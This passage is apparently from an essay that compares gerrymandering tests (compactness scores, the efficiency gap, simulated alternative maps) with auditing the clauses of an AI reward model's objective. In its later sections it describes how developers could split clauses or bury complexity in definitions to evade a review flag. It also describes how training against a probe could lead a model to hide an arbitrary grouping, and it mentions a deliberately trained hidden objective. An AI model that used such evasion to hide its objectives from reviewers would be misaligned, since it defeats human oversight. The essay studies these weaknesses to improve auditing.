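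*Expressive Harms, "Bizarre Districts," and Voting Rights* offers a rival interpretation of *Shaw*, in which the case concerns expressive harms, as distinct from more familiar material ones. On this reading, a district can do harm through the attitude it expresses, so its appearance may be part of the wrong and not just evidence of it. A published clause that refuses beds by nationality could likewise insult people even if no patient it excluded ever needed a bed. This interpretation seems less relevant to a boundary in a reward model's weights, where nobody can see it.

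### Why fair districts can look strange

Fair maps don't always have neat districts, which weakens shape as evidence. Alexeev and Mixon describe a square state with evenly mixed voters, 56% of whom support one party and 44% the other. When a computer program that ignores how people vote divides the state into five districts, all scoring above 0.70, the larger party wins every seat.

Alexeev and Mixon measure the unfairness by the efficiency gap, the difference between the two parties' wasted votes as a share of all votes. A vote is wasted if it goes to a losing candidate or if the winner didn't need it. The smaller party wastes all its votes, while the larger party wastes only those beyond half of each district's votes, so the gap is over 38%. Alexeev and Mixon then drew five districts by hand that reduced the gap to about 2%. The least compact of these districts scored about 0.12, so a threshold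 of 0.2 would flag the fairer map and pass the less fair one.

Their theorem shows that some arrangements of voters make this conflict unavoidable. No method of drawing districts can always keep populations roughly equal, keep every district compact and keep the efficiency gap below its maximum when the parties are nearly tied. Neat districts could still be fair under other arrangements, such as one where one party's voters all lived in the west and the other's in the east.

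Alexeev and Mixon (2024), in *Compact majority-minority districts almost never exist*, show that the problem is typical when a minority is evenly spread. Suppose every precinct has 60 majority voters and 40 minority voters. Each precinct that a district includes whole gives the majority a lead of 20. Splitting a precinct can give the minority a lead of at most 40, and only if the line picks out its voters perfectly. The district therefore has to split more than a third of the precincts it touches before the minority can outnumber the majority. A line that winds through so many precincts is very long, which lowers the score. With high probability, every such district satisfies

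$$PP \le \frac{C\,(\log n)^2}{(1-2\alpha)\,\sqrt{\beta n}},$$

where $n$ is the population, $\alpha$ is the minority's share of it, $\beta$ is the share of the population that the district must contain, and $C$ is a constant. As $n$ grows, the limit approaches zero. The theorem doesn't give a value for $C$, so it can't supply a threshold for a particular state.

People disagree about when a state should draw districts for a minority, but a state with a good reason to do so may have no neat way to draw them. A justified exception may also lack a neat boundary when the people it protects have little in common besides the reason for protecting them. For example, patients who refuse treatment can differ in age, illness and every other feature on the admission form.

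Mapmakers can also hide a bad purpose by drawing neat districts. Alexeev and Mixon (2017) conclude in *Partisan gerrymandering with geographically compact districts* that geometric features alone may fail to combat partisan gerrymandering.

### Maps of the same district, and maps that nobody drew

Even the ranking of districts by shape depends on the map projection. *The Gerrymandering Jumble* (Bar-Natan, Najt and Schutzman, 2019) proves that every projection reverses the order of some pair of regions under Polsby–Popper and two other common scores. For Polsby–Popper, the reason is that all circles score 1 on a flat map, while larger circles score higher than smaller ones on a globe.

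The size of this effect varies in practice. When Bar-Natan and colleagues used plain latitude and longitude as coordinates for real congressional districts, the Polsby–Popper rankings changed little. But the Reock score, which divides a district's area by that of the smallest circle around it, could change by more than 0.1, and the new Reock rankings had almost no correlation with the old ones. In *Gerrymandering and Compactness*, Barnes and Solomon (2018) found that projections designed for the United States changed scores by no more than 0.009 for 99% of districts, though map resolution also affected some scores.

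This is a useful precedent for how description length depends on vocabulary. Even if some pair of clauses provably switches order when the code changes, the clauses in a real objective may not. Reviewers could score the same objective in several reasonable codes and count how many pairs of clauses switch order. They could also vary the level of detail, since writing out the definition of "competent" lengthens a clause much as a more detailed map lengthens a coastline.

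To see how unusual an official district map is, researchers now often use a computer to draw thousands of alternatives that follow the legal rules but ignore how people vote. They then apply real votes to each map and compare the results. If a party wins three seats under the official map but five or more under 99% of the others, the state's geography probably doesn't explain the difference. *Fair redistricting is hard* (2018) cites studies of North Carolina and Wisconsin by Mattingly, whose work helped establish this approach.

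This method handles a winding coastline or a scattered population better than a fixed threshold does, because the alternative maps are drawn on the same geography. But it tests whether a map is unusual, not whether it is fair. In Alexeev and Mixon's evenly mixed state, most neutral maps would probably give the larger party all five seats, so a map that did the same would pass.

### Where the comparison fails

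Davis rejects the comparison between categories and borders entirely. A border doesn't help anyone predict what the land inside it is like, whereas the factory's machines use the label "blegg" to predict what they are about to drill. A clause in an objective can resemble a border or a predictive label. The rule "no beds for Swiss patients" sorts people as a border does, and it involves prediction only if someone also uses the word "Swiss" to infer something else about the patients. Davis's argument from bad predictions therefore applies more to an objective's labels than to its rules, while the courts' argument from purpose applies to both.

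Alternatives to an objective are also harder to generate than alternatives to a district map. Every state has to be divided into districts of roughly equal population, so a computer has clear rules for drawing other maps. A hospital doesn't need any exceptions, and nobody has listed the rules that an acceptable exception must obey. A reviewer could still try something similar, although no source seems to have tested it. If a manager says the nationality clause saves money, the reviewer could generate 1,000 other exclusions that save as much and count how many affect one nationality as heavily. If only five do, saving money is a poor explanation for choosing the nationality clause.

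The largest difference between electoral districts and reward models is motive. Legislators want to win seats, so people have good reason to be suspicious of an oddly shaped district. No one draws a reward model's boundaries, so they can't reveal anyone's purpose unless someone deliberately trained in a hidden objective, as Anthropic's researchers did. An irregular boundary in a reward model is more likely to come from noisy data or too few examples. It may still do harm, but the reviewer should check the training data for faults before looking for someone who intended it.

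### Drafters who know the test

A flag is most informative before anyone tries to avoid it. Once developers know that a reviewer will question any clause over 25 bits, they can make a bad clause pass without changing its effect. The clause that excluded five kinds of "disreputable" patient took 30 bits to state without that word. Developers could split it into five clauses of 6 bits each, all below the threshold. They could also move the complexity into the definition of a term such as "disreputable". Counting a term's whole definition toward the first clause that uses it prevents this second workaround, but it doesn't stop developers from splitting clauses.

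Limiting the length of the whole objective would stop developers from gaining by splitting clauses, but it could also rule out a justified exception while permitting a prejudiced clause. Ranking by severity takes 6 bits, so the rule takes 18 bits with the nationality clause and 30 with the exception for refusal or futility. A 25-bit limit would allow only the version with the nationality clause. A well-meaning developer might delete the exception to meet the limit.

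Training could have similar effects without anyone intending them. Suppose developers penalise a reward model for relying on groups of cases that a probe learns slowly. The model might stop treating those cases differently, which is what the developers want. But it might develop a compact representation of the same arbitrary group, so that the probe learns it quickly and the flag disappears. Or it might lose a rare but justified exception, much as Abudy and colleagues' search removed part of a correct rule for matching brackets.

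Developers can reduce these risks by using the measures only to inspect an objective, never as a training target. Reviewers can keep some of their tests private, and check which patients get beds as well as how the rules look.

### What a flag is worth to a reviewer

Suppose an objective has 1,000 clauses, of which 5% are morally arbitrary, and a moderately good measure flags 60% of the arbitrary clauses and 20% of the rest. With these invented figures, the measure flags 220 clauses, 30 of which are arbitrary. A flagged clause therefore has about a 14% chance of being arbitrary, compared with 5% for a clause picked at random.

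| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Justified | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| **Total** | **220** | **780** | **1,000** |
| **Share that is arbitrary** | **14%** | **2.6%** | **5%** |

A flagged clause is nearly three times as likely to be arbitrary as a clause picked at random, but it is still probably justified. Deleting everything flagged would remove more than six justified clauses for each arbitrary one.

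The flag is much more useful for deciding what to read first. If each review takes half an hour, reviewers will spend 110 hours on the flagged clauses and find an arbitrary one about every 3 hours 40 minutes, assuming they recognise it. In the unflagged clauses, they will find one about every 19 and a half hours. But the unflagged clauses contain 40% of all the arbitrary ones, probably including the nationality clause, so reviewers should read clauses about nationality, race and other likely subjects of prejudice whether or not the measure flags them.

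They should also consider where a clause came from. A flag that is three times as common among arbitrary clauses as among justified ones multiplies the odds that a clause is arbitrary by three:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.60}{0.20} = \frac{3}{19},$$

which is a probability of about 14%. If the clauses came from a supplier who profited from certain exclusions, and 30% of them were arbitrary, the same flag would raise the probability to 56%. This may be why shape has seemed so persuasive in court, where judges already knew that legislators had a motive.

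A second measure helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two have the same error rates and err independently, a clause that both flag has a 32% chance of being arbitrary. Description length and a test for names are closer to independent than two slightly different bit counts, which would mostly flag the same clauses.

Evasion weakens the flag by making arbitrary clauses look more like justified ones. If developers rewrite half of the 30 arbitrary clauses the measure would have caught so that they escape the flag, 15 of the remaining 205 flagged clauses are arbitrary, or about 7%. If the measure flags only 20% of the arbitrary clauses, the share falls to 5%, and reviewers would do just as well picking clauses at random. Reviewers can detect this loss of accuracy by regularly checking a random sample of unflagged clauses to see whether arbitrary ones are still rarer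 there than among the flagged clauses.
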